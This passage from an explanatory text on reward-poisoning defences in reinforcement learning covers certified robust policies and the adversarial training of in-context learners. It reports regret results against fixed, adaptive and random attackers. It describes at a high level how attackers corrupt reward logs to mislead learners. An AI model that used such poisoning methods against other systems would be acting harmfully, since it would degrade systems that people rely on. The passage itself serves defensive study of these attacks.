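A defender who knows the attacker's method and margin can infer that the true rewards are 6.9 + z for A and 7 − z for B, where z is unknown but not negative. If the agent chooses each action half of the time, z cancels out and the agent earns 6.95 on average. No other mix of the two actions guarantees a higher average. The method extends this reasoning to problems with several states, and certifies that the policy's true return is at least as high as its return under the poisoned rewards.

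The guarantee can still leave the agent far from the best policy, which would earn 9 here. In a four-state example from Banihashem and colleagues, the best policy has a true score of 0.34, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defence's policy 0.03. If the defender assumes too small a margin, the poisoned rewards look genuine and the protection disappears. The theory also requires a finite problem with known transition probabilities. The method starts from a complete table of rewards rather than individual records, so a robust loss can only be used beforehand, to estimate that table.

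### Training against an attacker

An in-context learner is a model trained on many tasks so that it can use a log of actions and rewards from a new task to choose good actions without changing its parameters. False rewards in this log mislead it much as false training data mislead an ordinary learner. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, trained such a model together with attackers that learned to lower its true reward.

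Their main tests used bandits with five actions, average rewards between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At each of 500 steps, the attacker had a 40% chance of being able to change the reward. This much contamination can shift even a median by 0.97 standard deviations, or 0.29, but the best two actions differ by only 0.17 on average. The table shows regret, so lower is better.

| Learner | Attacker trained against it | Random attack | No attack |
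|---|---|---|---|
| In-context, adversarially trained | 24.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| In-context, ordinary training | 59.4 | 27.2 | 11.5 |
| Upper-confidence-bound with a trimmed mean | 82.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training helped greatly against trained attackers, including ones trained against other learners, but the trimmed mean did much better than adversarial training against random attacks. The adversarially trained model seems to have learned the patterns of purposeful attacks, which causes errors when the changes are random.

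The attackers in the table add a fixed amount to the reward of each action. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which use the history of the task. One of these raised the regret of the model trained on fixed attacks to 88.1, about the same as the trimmed-mean learner's 85.1. A model trained against adaptive attackers had a regret of 37.1, but its regret without any attack was 21.3.

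In a small grid world, the adversarially trained in-context model earned 241 under attack, compared with 237 for the natural policy gradient, which had first trained for 100 episodes. The in-context model needs far less practice on each new task. But adversarial training gives no certificate, and someone must supply the best action for every practice task. Sasnauskas and colleagues compared their model with robust estimators but did not combine the two.
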